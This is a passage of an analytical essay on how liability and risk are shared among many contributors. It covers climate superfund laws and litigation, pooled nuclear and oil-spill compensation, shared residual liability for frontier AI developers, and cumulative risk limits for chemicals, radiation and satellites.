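The simplicity creates some problems. In the example, a company with 0.99 billion tonnes would owe nothing, while one with 1.01 billion would owe about $189 million. Because the total is fixed, the companies that pay also appear to cover the shares of those that are too small or out of New York's reach. California refused to make the remaining DES makers do this. A barrel that one company pumps and another refines can also count against both.

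A company's share of the bill depends partly on the period over which the state compares the warming effects of different gases. New York uses 20 years when it converts emissions of methane and other gases into their carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of methane from fossil fuels has about 83 times the effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but about 30 times over 100 years. Suppose one company emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane, and another emits 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and no methane. The first company would owe 46% of their joint bill under the 100-year comparison and 55% under the 20-year one.

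A charge for past emissions also gives companies no direct reason to emit less, since nothing they do now can lower what they owe. They might cut emissions if they expected another such law later, but the main purpose of these acts is to raise money.

### Why federal judges blocked New York

Twenty-two states, led by West Virginia, sued to stop the New York act, and so did coal companies, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. In May 2025 the federal government sued New York and Vermont separately, in complaints that Georgetown Law's *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes* describes as nearly identical.

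Judge Brenda Sannes ruled against New York State on August 31, 2026, largely because of a 2021 federal appeals court decision that she had to follow. In that case, New York City had sued five oil companies for the cost of adapting to climate change. The appeals court dismissed the suit, reasoning that pollution crossing state borders needs a single federal rule and that a claim over global emissions was "simply beyond the limits of state law". Sannes saw no important difference between the city's lawsuit and the state's act.

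Judge Sannes rejected New York's argument that the act only raised money and did not regulate emissions. Under the earlier decision, a state may apply its own law to cross-border air pollution only if allowed by the federal Clean Air Act, which lets people sue only under the law of the state the pollution came from. Sannes also found that charging foreign producers would interfere with US foreign policy.

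The ruling did not depend on whether the shares could be measured. New York had submitted a statement from Justin Mankin, one of the two researchers behind the Chevron estimate, and the companies and states had asked the judge to exclude it. Because New York would have lost even with perfect numbers, Sannes did not need to decide whether to exclude the statement.

In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which had been the basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. New York argued that the Clean Air Act could hardly displace a state's law on emissions that the EPA no longer wished to control. Sannes ruled that Congress had left it to the agency to decide whether and how to regulate, so the agency's decision not to regulate doesn't give New York the power to do so. That may well be the right reading of the precedents, but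 it means that a state can't charge for the damage or count on the federal government to limit it.

A second federal judge in New York ruled against the act in September (Law360, *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again*). New York has appealed both decisions (*New York appeals climate Superfund rulings*, 2026). A federal court heard the challenges to Vermont's act in March 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Vermont is in the same appeals circuit as New York, so the 2021 decision is a serious obstacle there too.

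### Boulder at the US Supreme Court

In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies Suncor and ExxonMobil for some of the local costs of climate change. Colorado's highest court let the case go ahead in 2025 and declined to follow the reasoning of the New York City decision. The companies appealed, and the US Supreme Court agreed to decide whether federal law rules out such claims.

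The court heard the case on October 5, 2026, and had not decided it by early December. ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) described the justices as split and looking for a consensus. According to Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter*, they seemed reluctant to hold that the US Constitution forbids such lawsuits, but also doubted that the lawsuits could work. Kusnetz's *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (2026) notes that more than two dozen similar claims may depend on the result.

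The claimants in these cases accuse the companies of misleading the public about climate change and obstructing efforts to reduce emissions. This lets them allege wrongful conduct even though selling oil is legal. But it makes responsibility harder to divide, because there is no unit for measuring a company's share of the deception, whereas its share of the oil is on record. A small producer that ran a large advertising campaign might deserve more of the blame than it would get based on its output alone.

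A victory for Boulder would only allow the case to continue. The companies could still argue at trial that their emissions were too small a part of the total to have caused Boulder's losses.

### The "drop in the ocean" defence

Nearly every defendant in a climate case can argue that its own contribution is a tiny share of the total. Some American judges have accepted a version of this argument. In 2009 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim by Kivalina, an Alaskan village that was losing its land to erosion, partly because nobody could trace the erosion to any particular company's emissions. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2012 on different grounds, holding that the Clean Air Act had displaced the claim.

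Other courts have rejected the defence, mostly in cases against governments. In 2007 the US Supreme Court allowed Massachusetts to challenge the EPA's refusal to regulate emissions from new vehicles. The agency had argued that its rules would achieve little while emissions in countries such as China and India were growing. The justices answered, by five votes to four, that governments rarely solve a huge problem all at once and that a partial reduction still helps.

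The Dutch Supreme Court went further in 2019, in a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda. The Netherlands produces well under 1% of the world's emissions, but the court ordered the country to cut its emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It reasoned that any country could escape responsibility if a small share were an excuse, and that no reduction is negligible because the world can emit only a limited amount more before warming becomes dangerous.

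In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what countries owe one another over climate change. It said scientists can determine each country's total contribution to global emissions, including past emissions. An injured country may therefore make a claim against any country that has broken its obligations, even though many others have contributed.

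The court said that a country acts wrongfully when it breaks a legal duty, for example by failing to take reasonable steps to control emissions from private companies. Emitting is not wrongful in itself, so the opinion does not make countries pay for every tonne. If a country emitted 100 million tonnes when reasonable policies would have held it to 80 million, only the extra 20 million would seem to be wrongful. The injured country would also have to prove a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its own loss. The opinion is not binding, and the court did not calculate anyone's share.

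These answers seem right about the size of a contribution. If a company caused 0.47% of a problem, that is a reason to charge it 0.47% of the cost rather than nothing. The Hamm court reasoned this way. Its reasoning also limits who can be sued, because the court was concerned with large emitters, not everyone who drives a car.

The defence is stronger when a defendant argues that somebody else would have emitted the same tonne. In 2024 an appeals court in The Hague overturned an order requiring Shell to cut its emissions by 45%, including those from the fuel its customers burn. The judges agreed that Shell has a duty to help limit climate change. But they thought Shell could meet the target simply by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, which its competitors would then sell instead. The environmental group behind the case took it to the Dutch Supreme Court.

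An order against one company may change who sells the fuel without changing how much people burn. That is a good objection to such an order, but a much weaker one to making companies pay for emissions that have already happened. A company that says a rival would have sold the same oil is like the camper who says the neighbor's fire would have burned the lodge anyway.

The EPA revived the defence when it withdrew its finding in February 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York, the agency concluded that regulating new vehicles would have "no material impact" on the global climate problem. A government that applied this reasoning to each source of emissions separately could end up regulating almost none of them.

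### What made the shares possible

Climate change could be divided into shares because of some unusual physical facts and the production records that companies kept. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the global climate whether it comes from Germany or Texas, so everyone's contribution can be added together. The effects also grow almost in proportion to total emissions, so a court does not have to determine whose tonne came first or which one pushed the climate past some limit. For business reasons unrelated to liability, companies recorded how much coal, oil and gas they produced.

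Even so, few defendants have paid. RWE owed nothing. New York had barely begun to work out who owed what under its climate superfund law when the first ruling came (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*). Boulder has spent eight years arguing about whether it may sue.

Part of the explanation is that emissions mix in the atmosphere, which makes the tonnes easy to add up but also spreads every company's contribution across the world. Each claimant therefore asks a local court to judge emissions from nearly everywhere, and American judges have readily said that this is a job for Congress or diplomats. Congress could overcome the objection about state power by passing a law, and a treaty could deal with foreign producers. Governments have agreed on an international system that pays victims of oil spills from tankers.

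## Who pays when the loss is larger than any one company can bear?

A large oil spill can cost more than the tanker's owner can pay, and an AI catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, illustrates the possible scale with the Covid-19 pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most a sixteenth of that.

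Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% yearly risk of causing a $16 trillion loss. The public's expected loss is $160 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $10 billion. A precaution that halved the risk would save the public $80 billion a year and the company $5 billion. If it cost $6 billion a year, a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Such a company takes only as much care as a $1 trillion loss would justify, however much larger the actual loss would be.

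Under Weil's proposal, the company would pay punitive damages earlier, after a smaller accident. In the nuclear and oil industries, companies instead help pay for accidents they did not cause.

### A bill for every nuclear reactor

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because it believed nobody would build commercial nuclear plants without a limit on liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of compensation for victims. Operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each plant site. If an accident costs more than that, operators owe an equal share of the excess for every large reactor in the country, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this limit to $165.9 million. The payment is called a retrospective premium because operators owe it only after an accident.

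If an accident at one reactor did $2 billion of damage, for example, the insurers would pay $500 million and each of the 95 reactors in the pool would owe about $15.8 million. The most that victims could receive is:

$0.5 billion + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion

Operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the pool's full amount would take more than six years. This protects operators from a sudden bill but could make victims wait. In return for the limit, operators accept all liability for an accident and give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. Victims therefore don't have to work out whether the operator or one of its suppliers was at fault.

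The biggest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of the $140 million of insurance then available. No accident has used up the private insurance, so no operator has yet had to pay a retrospective premium.

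Critics say the liability limit is a subsidy. Nuclear companies do not have to insure against damage above the limit, so their electricity looks cheaper than it really is. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If an accident at one American reactor did $90 billion of damage, the industry would owe $16.3 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should cover any of the other $73.7 billion. Fukushima involved three reactors, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, still only about half the damage.

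Supporters of the Price-Anderson Act argue that victims can count on being paid and may get more money, sooner, than through ordinary lawsuits. A utility with $10 billion could pay no more than that by itself, whereas the industry's pool could pay $16.3 billion. But with the pool paying, the utility that had the accident would keep most of its money. If it owned one reactor, it would owe a retrospective premium of $165.9 million, the same as a utility whose only reactor had run perfectly. The act therefore seems much better at compensating victims than at punishing carelessness. That is tolerable in the nuclear industry because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses every reactor and can penalize unsafe operators before an accident.

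### A few pence on every tonne of oil

After a tanker spill, the ship's owner is liable even without fault, but only up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. An international fund can then raise the total, including the owner's payment, to as much as 203 million special drawing rights per spill, a unit based on several major currencies. Some countries have joined a supplementary fund that raises this limit to 750 million. IOPC Funds (2017), the organization that runs both funds, put these limits at $277 million and just over $1 billion.

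The money comes from companies that receive oil, not from shipowners. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year must contribute, and each pays the same amount per tonne. By the end of 2025, the main fund had decided to collect £45 million for the *Marine Honour* spill of June 2024 (IOPC Funds, 2025). This came to about 3 pence for every tonne received in 2023, the year before the spill. A company that had received 10 million tonnes that year would owe about £304,000.

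The main oil fund, unlike the nuclear pool, has paid for many accidents. It collected £131.5 million for the *Hebei Spirit* spill of 2007 and later returned £7.3 million it did not need. For the *Erika* spill of 1999, it collected £118 million and returned £51.2 million. The supplementary fund has collected money only for its running costs.

Tonnage is easy to measure, but it shows only how much oil a company receives, not how carefully the company chooses ships. A refinery that hires only modern, well-run tankers pays the same rate as one that hires the cheapest ship available. The fund also counts oil every time it arrives at a port by sea, so it can charge twice for a cargo that makes two voyages. At 3 pence a tonne, few companies have much reason to care, but they would care far more if only five companies were paying for a catastrophe that cost trillions.

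Governments have also changed the shares for reasons unrelated to risk. In 2006 Japan accounted for almost 32% of the oil that counted toward the supplementary fund, but a temporary rule capped its share of the bill at 20% and moved the excess to companies in other countries. The Price-Anderson Act counts a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors as a single reactor, so the plant would owe at most $165.9 million after a severe accident instead of almost $1 billion.

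### Friedman's plan for AI companies

Ben Gil Friedman, then an American law student, proposed a similar pool for frontier AI developers in October 2025. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest. Friedman calls this shared residual liability. It goes further than joint and several liability, which applies only to companies that helped cause the harm.

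The plan is modeled on the guaranty associations that American states use for insurance. When an insurer becomes insolvent, an association collects money from other insurers to pay the claims of the insolvent company's customers. Riskier AI companies would pay larger shares. A formula could estimate each company's risk from the computing power it uses, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI, although how well computing power measures risk is debatable. US bank regulators similarly use a formula to set what each bank pays for deposit insurance.

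In the running example of five companies with $20 billion each, shared residual liability with equal shares would have the same result as dividing the $100 billion loss by equal market shares. Every company would pay $20 billion, the victims would recover in full, and each company's expected payments would rise from $200 million a year to about $1 billion. But a single catastrophe would bankrupt the whole industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Price-Anderson avoids this by limiting what operators pay for each reactor.

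One worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear part of the cost. Friedman's main answer, that rivals would pay nothing until the responsible company had run out of money, is convincing. In the example, that company loses its whole $20 billion with or without the plan, so the plan gives it no new reason to be careless.

However, Friedman is not sure that companies should have to go bankrupt first. A company might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous competitor. Rivals could instead start paying once the damages passed a fixed sum, but that would bring back the moral hazard. If the responsible company paid only the first $5 billion, it would expect to pay $50 million a year for its own accidents instead of $200 million. Friedman suggests reducing this moral hazard by treating the rivals'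 payments as a loan that the company must repay, or by restricting its access to government grants.

Friedman also points out that judgment-proof companies already take risks at other people's expense. Under the plan, rival companies would bear the losses instead of the public. Rivals know the technology and have a reason to object, and they would want to watch a company more closely the more reckless it became.

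### Would rivals really watch one another?

Suppose each of the five companies could eliminate its own risk by spending $500 million a year. This would be a good use of money, since each company's risk costs the public $1 billion a year. The table shows what a company would expect to pay each year under shared residual liability with equal shares, including the $500 million if it chooses to eliminate its risk.

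| Companies taking the precaution | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a careless company |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1 billion |
| One | $1.3 billion | $800 million |
| Four | $700 million | $200 million |
| All five | $500 million | – |

A company saves $300 million by skipping the precaution, whatever the others do. But if all five skip it, each pays $1 billion, twice what it would pay if all took it. The companies therefore have a strong reason to reach a safety agreement, as Friedman expects, and a strong reason to break it. The formula would not solve this problem, because testing a model more carefully does not change its size or the company's revenue.

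The economist Bengt Holmström described the general problem in 1982. When a team divides everything it produces among its members, a member who works harder does all the extra work but gets only part of the benefit, so everyone does too little. Holmström showed that a large penalty on every member can fix this, provided that the penalties can add up to more than the loss. *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* (Segerson, 2022) reviews this work and the research that followed.

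Kathleen Segerson applied the idea to pollution in 1988. Suppose four farms pollute a lake, and a regulator can measure the total pollution but not each farm's share. An extra tonne does $1,000 of harm. If the farms split the cost, a farm that releases another tonne pays only $250. Under Segerson's charge, the farms pay nothing if the lake meets a target, and each pays $1,000 for every tonne above it, no matter who released it. The regulator collects $4,000 for each $1,000 of harm, but every farm has the right incentive because it pays for the full harm of any tonne it adds above the target.

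A simple fine on every farm when the lake misses the target is less reliable. A farm that expects the others to pollute too much will see no point in making an effort, because it will be fined anyway.

Segerson's charge would not work for judgment-proof AI companies. After a $100 billion catastrophe, each of the five companies would owe the full $100 billion, but none has more than $20 billion. Shared residual liability is closer to splitting the $1,000 among the farms, which gives the right incentives only if the members cooperate.

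### What happened in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people who can talk to one another often cooperate. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008) tested charges on a group's total pollution in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*. Pollution was close to the ideal level when participants could not communicate, and well below it when they could. Under some charges of this kind, a group can save money by cutting pollution more than is worthwhile for society.

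*Is the “average Pigouvian tax” robust to the size of the group* (Sarr, Bchir and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest test of a split charge, an experiment with 160 students in Strasbourg. In each round, students in fixed groups of four or eight chose how many of 20 tokens to invest. Investing more earned them more, up to a point, but also added to the group's total, which stood for pollution. If the total passed a target, the researchers divided the cost of the excess equally among the members. Students could talk before every fourth round, starting with the fifth.

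Students in groups of four chose the ideal amount 78.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% in groups of eight. This is less reassuring for an industry with only a few companies than it could seem, because students in the larger groups also lost more by cooperating alone. A student who stuck to the target while everyone else ignored it earned 32% less than if nobody had cooperated, compared with 22.5% less in the groups of four. In other groups of eight, a lower charge reduced this penalty to about 10%, and students chose the ideal amount 84.9% of the time. The fear of being the only careful one seems to matter at least as much as the number of members.

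Communication in these experiments was free. In related experiments for a doctoral thesis, Sarr (2013) found that players chose not to communicate when they had to pay for it. Safety talks between AI companies would also have drawbacks, including the risk of revealing trade secrets or breaking competition law. Friedman would add an antitrust exemption to deal with the legal risk.

AI companies would face other difficulties that the students did not. The students learned the group's total after every round, whereas AI companies might not discover that a rival had broken an agreement until something went badly wrong. The students also weren't competing for customers, while a developer that spends an extra three months testing a model could lose business to a rival that doesn't. According to the abstract of *Performance of the ambient tax*, no government had ever used a charge on total pollution,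 so there is no record of how real companies respond to one.

Kotchen and Segerson (2020) conclude in *The Use of Group-Level Approaches to Environmental and Natural Resource Policy* that the success of a policy that relies on group members to coordinate depends on whether they have an institution that can enforce their agreements. The nuclear industry has one, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety advice (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

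This is the best evidence that companies in a dangerous industry can police one another. It is weaker evidence that a shared bill leads them to do so, because the utilities also feared that another accident would destroy public trust and bring tougher regulation. Most American utilities had regional monopolies at the time, so they could help one another without losing customers. AI developers would probably need an inspector with similar powers, and they would have less reason to create one voluntarily.

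### Lessons from nuclear insurance

Trout would use insurance to put pressure on each company directly. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. They would have to carry insurance, and their liability would be capped. No other company would be liable to the victims.

A company's own wealth already limits what it can pay, so a legal limit set well above that, as Trout proposes, should add little incentive for carelessness. If one of the five companies had to insure against the full $100 billion loss, a fair premium for its 1% risk would be $1 billion a year. If the company eliminated the risk for $500 million, and the insurer recognized this, the company would save the whole premium. It would take the precaution without an agreement with its rivals, which is a major advantage over shared residual liability.

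Trout also thinks that raising the limit far above about $200 billion would only lead companies to do less, without making them more careful. That is a questionable reason to stop there, because if a project might cause a trillion-dollar disaster, not doing it may be the best precaution.

The insurer would have to judge the risk without much accident data. Nuclear insurers have dealt with this by studying how accidents could happen and sending engineers to inspect plants. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that the best arrangement for AI would be a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, that covered catastrophic risks for a few major developers. Without competitors, it would not be tempted to charge too little to win customers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the government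 makes this insurance compulsory.

A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI argues, however, that insurers are unlikely to model many of the most serious AI risks accurately or to persuade their customers to take meaningful precautions. If that is right, a careless developer could pay about the same premium as a careful one, and insurance would spread the cost of accidents without preventing them.

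Insurance also depends on liability. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to its suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. A company that does not expect to be liable has no reason to buy liability insurance. Requiring it by law does not help much, because the insurer would expect few claims and could charge even a dangerous company a low premium. Shared residual liability has the same weakness, as Friedman acknowledges, because rivals have nothing to cover if courts never hold the first company liable.

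### When the pool is too small

Pooling five equal companies multiplies the money available by five, so five companies worth $1 trillion each could pay at most $5 trillion of a $16 trillion loss. They would probably pay much less, because a company's market value is not cash. After a catastrophe, governments might restrict every frontier developer and investors might abandon them all, so the companies could lose most of their value just when they had to pay. The oil fund does not have this problem, because the refineries that finance it keep receiving oil after a tanker sinks.

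More money would have to come from outside the industry. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published by AI Frontiers (2026), proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest in normal years but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Governments could also cover losses above what private insurers can bear, as some already do for nuclear accidents. But Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether the public should back private AI companies when the technology does not clearly provide a public good. Like the nuclear limit, government backing could subsidize the most dangerous activities.

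None of this money would help after human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim it. The prospect of payment would not deter a company either, since it would expect never to have to pay. A premium paid in advance could still make the company more careful, but a law would have to require it, because no insurer would need to hold money for a claim that nobody could make. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to investigate and reduce the risks of frontier AI before harm occurs. To control the total risk from several companies, such a body would have to add their risks together, as environmental regulators already try to do for chemicals.

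## How do regulators add up risks from many sources?

For most of the twentieth century, American regulators assessed each pesticide separately, and often considered only one way it could enter the body, such as through food. A child could eat traces of several similar pesticides in one meal, each within its own limit, without anyone having checked whether the combination was safe.

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 changed the test for tolerances, the maximum pesticide residues that the EPA allows on food. *The Food Quality Protection Act* (Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues, 1998) describes the new standard as a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from all of a person's exposure to the pesticide. EPA's *Cumulative Risk Assessment Update for PPDC* (2016) explains that the agency must also consider other substances that share a "common mechanism of toxicity". A cumulative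 risk assessment is an official estimate of the combined risk from several sources or substances.

Two substances have a common mechanism if they cause the same toxic effect through essentially the same series of biochemical events, according to EPA's *Common Mechanism Groups; Cumulative Exposure and Risk Assessment*. The organophosphates, a large family of insecticides, all block an enzyme that nerves need to work. A pesticide that damages nerves in another way does not belong to the group, even if a child eats it along with an organophosphate. By 2012 the EPA had assessed five groups of pesticides under the act (EPA's *Assessing Pesticide Cumulative Risk* describes the program).

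### The hazard index

The simplest way to combine several chemicals is to compare each exposure with a reference dose, the daily amount that people can probably take in for a lifetime without appreciable harm. Dividing the exposure by the reference dose shows how much of the safe amount a person has used up. The hazard index is the sum of these fractions:

hazard index = E₁/RfD₁ + E₂/RfD₂ + … + Eₙ/RfDₙ

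Here E is the exposure to each chemical and RfD is its reference dose. If a person's exposures to three chemicals are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 of their reference doses, a regulator who checked them one at a time would approve all three. But the hazard index is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2, which is above the safe level of 1.

An index of 1.2 means that the combined exposure has used up some of the safety margin that regulators build into reference doses. It doesn't mean that anyone will fall ill, and unlike the 4.9% for the five companies, it is not a probability.

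Adding all three fractions makes sense only if the chemicals can harm the same organ in a similar way. If the first reference dose is set to protect the liver and the other two are set to protect the kidneys, the index is 0.5 for the liver and 0.7 for the kidneys, and the mixture passes.

A hazard index can be a legal limit as well as a warning. In 2024 the EPA set a maximum index of 1 for mixtures of certain PFAS in drinking water. In May 2025, however, it said it intended to withdraw the limit.

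### Six phthalates in one cup

Phthalates are chemicals that make plastics more flexible. People usually absorb several at a time from food, dust and many household products. In December 2025 the EPA published a combined analysis of six of them, the *Technical Support Document for the Cumulative Risk Analysis*. When pregnant rats receive any of the six, their male fetuses produce less testosterone, which can lead to malformed reproductive organs and reduced fertility. The agency left out a seventh phthalate because it damages the liver but does not have this effect.

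The six differ a good deal in strength, so adding their weights would be misleading. The EPA therefore converted each dose into the equivalent dose of one of them, DBP, which researchers had tested most thoroughly at low doses. The conversion rate is called a relative potency factor. It takes about 149 milligrams of DBP per kilogram of body weight per day to cut fetal testosterone by 40%, but only 90 milligrams of a related chemical called DCHP. DCHP's factor is therefore:

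149 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.66

Each milligram of DCHP counts as 1.66 milligrams of DBP. A weaker phthalate, DINP, has a factor of 0.21.

The EPA estimated people's intake of each phthalate from urine samples collected in 2017 and 2018 for a national health survey. The table shows the EPA's calculation for Black women aged 16 to 49 with high exposures, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day. DCHP is missing because the survey stopped testing for it after 2010, since so few people had measurable amounts.

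| Phthalate | Daily intake | Relative potency | Intake in DBP equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHP | 4.28 | 0.84 | 3.60 |
| DBP | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| BBP | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| DIBP | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| DINP | 3.40 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Total | | | 5.16 |

The women took in almost as much DINP as DEHP, but DEHP accounts for 70% of the total and DINP for only 14%. The total is a somewhat cautious estimate, because it adds the 95th percentile for each chemical, and few women would be near the top for all five.

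To judge whether 5.16 micrograms is too much, the EPA started from a dose of DBP that should have only a small effect in humans, 2,100 micrograms per kilogram per day. It required exposures to be at least 30 times lower, which leaves an allowance of 70 micrograms that it calls a "risk cup". Exposure from everyday life takes up 7.4% of the cup for the women and 15.5% for boys aged three to five, the most exposed group in the analysis.

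Everyday exposure matters more to someone who also handles phthalates at work. A typical woman who applies certain paints containing DCHP takes in about 40.8 micrograms per kilogram on a working day, or 67.7 in DBP equivalents. That is 97% of the acceptable total, and the 5.16 micrograms from everyday life bring her to 104%, over the limit even though neither exposure exceeds it alone.

However, the EPA also calculated the risk using a safe dose from DCHP's own studies instead of converting to DBP, and the same worker's cup was then only about 58% full. The agency chose this second method for DCHP because it is based on six studies covering a range of harmful effects, some of them at low doses, while the potency factor is based on three studies of one effect at higher doses. That reason is sensible, but the difference between the results shows how much they can depend on the conversion rate.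 The most heavily exposed painters exceed the limit under both methods, roughly 9 times over by one and 17 times over by the other.

### When doses do not simply add

Both the hazard index and relative potency factors treat chemicals in a group as stronger or weaker versions of one another. This works only if their relative potency is about the same at every dose. The factor for DCHP is nearly constant, at 1.67, 1.71 or 1.66 depending on whether the EPA compares doses that reduce testosterone by 5%, 10% or 40%. For BBP, the EPA had data to compare doses only at the 40% reduction, so it had to assume that the same factor holds at the much lower doses people encounter.

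Chemicals can also make one another more dangerous. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman studied American insulation workers in 1979 and found that asbestos alone raised the death rate from lung cancer about fivefold, and smoking alone about elevenfold. Smokers exposed to asbestos had about 53 times the normal rate, rather than the roughly 15 times they would have had if the two increases had added together. Some combinations have the opposite effect because one chemical blocks or slows another.

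Regulators usually assume that doses add unless they have evidence of an interaction. Where chemicals cause the same disease in unrelated ways, regulators can combine the probabilities instead, as with the five companies. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 20 chemicals form 190 pairs, not counting mixtures of three or more. But simple addition could badly underestimate the risk when sources reinforce one another, as drivers do when they race.

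### What the phthalate assessment changed

In January the EPA (2026) published final evaluations of five of the six phthalates, a year after finishing the one for DINP. It found that all five pose an unreasonable risk because of specific uses (National Law Review, *EPA Completes Risk Evaluation for Five Phthalates*, 2026). Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, that finding requires the agency to regulate. EHS Today's *EPA to Regulate Uses of Five Phthalate Chemicals* (2026) describes plans to restrict dozens of uses, mainly to protect workers and the environment.

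The EPA made a separate legal finding for each chemical because it had to decide whether each one poses an unreasonable risk. It added everyday exposure to the exposure from one phthalate in one job or product at a time, but did not add up the different phthalates a worker might handle on the same shift. For DBP, DCHP and DIBP, including everyday exposure reduces the safety margin by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.2, which can change the finding only for a use already close to the limit.

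Measuring urine gave the EPA a total that includes sources it doesn't regulate under this law, such as food packaging and cosmetics. It also avoids some of the gaps in estimates made separately for each route into the body. The UCSF Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment, for instance, complained that the draft's separate estimate for indoor dust should also have covered phthalates that people breathe in or absorb through the skin. But a urine sample can't show whether a phthalate came from a takeaway box or a shower curtain, so the EPA knows the total fairly well but not which companies are responsible for it. Climate researchers have nearly the reverse problem, because they can count each oil company's emissions but struggle to measure the damage.

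For pesticides, EPA relies mainly on two documents. *Guidance for Identifying Pesticide Chemicals and Other Substances* (1999) covers how to identify a common mechanism, and *Guidance on Cumulative Risk Assessment of Pesticide Chemicals* (2002) covers the assessment itself. For industrial chemicals, EPA published draft principles in 2023, along with a proposal for phthalates that independent scientists reviewed that year. The reviewers were wary of combining rough estimates from the separate evaluations with more detailed ones, which is partly why the final analysis relies on the national survey.

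### Leaving room for other sources of radiation

The EPA could add up the risks from phthalates because they lower the same hormone, their doses could be expressed in a common unit, and adding those doses was a reasonable way to combine them. A regulator also has to identify every source, which is often harder. Radiation regulators deal with this partly by leaving a margin for sources they have not counted.

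Regulators measure radiation doses in a common unit, the sievert, which accounts for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. They can therefore add a dose from a power station directly to one from a waste site. Regulators assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, although scientists dispute whether this is true of very small doses. On that assumption, one millisievert (a thousandth of a sievert) adds roughly 1 in 20,000 to a person's lifetime risk of cancer.

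The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries broadly follow, recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together. The limit excludes medical treatment and natural radiation, which averages about 2.4 millisieverts a year worldwide. For workers the limit is 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year.

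Each source also has a lower ceiling, called a constraint. The commission recommends a constraint of no more than about 0.3 millisieverts a year for public exposure from radioactive waste disposal. Britain uses 0.3 for any single new source and 0.5 for a whole site. The operator of a planned facility can check its design against the constraint without knowing what anyone else emits, but must still reduce doses further where that is reasonable.

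Three sources at 0.3 millisieverts each give a person 0.9, which is within the limit, but a fourth brings the total to 1.2, which exceeds it. The constraint therefore protects people only if few of them are near four large sources. That is usually true, because radiation weakens with distance and nuclear sites are rarely close together. It would not be true of a danger that reaches everyone, as an AI catastrophe might, because every new source would add to everyone's total risk, however far away they were.

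A constraint can still leave room for newcomers. To hold the total risk from AI companies to 2% a year, a regulator could limit each of the five companies in the running example to 0.3% and keep about 0.5% in reserve. Once the reserve ran out, it would have to lower the constraint or refuse new companies.

### Ten thousand satellites

Many safety rules limit the risk from each source but not the total risk. Under US government guidelines, when a satellite falls back to Earth, its debris should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone. The Federal Communications Commission uses the same figure when it licenses commercial satellites. This was a cautious rule when satellites were few and large ones fell only occasionally.

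Companies now operate thousands of satellites at once. If 10,000 satellites each have exactly the permitted risk, the expected number of casualties is:

10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1

The chance that at least one person is hurt is about 63%, assuming the accidents are independent. To hold the whole group to the 1-in-10,000 limit, each satellite's risk could be no more than 1 in 100 million. The risk also recurs with each new generation of satellites, so an operator that replaces them every five years can expect to injure or kill one person every five years while complying with the rule.

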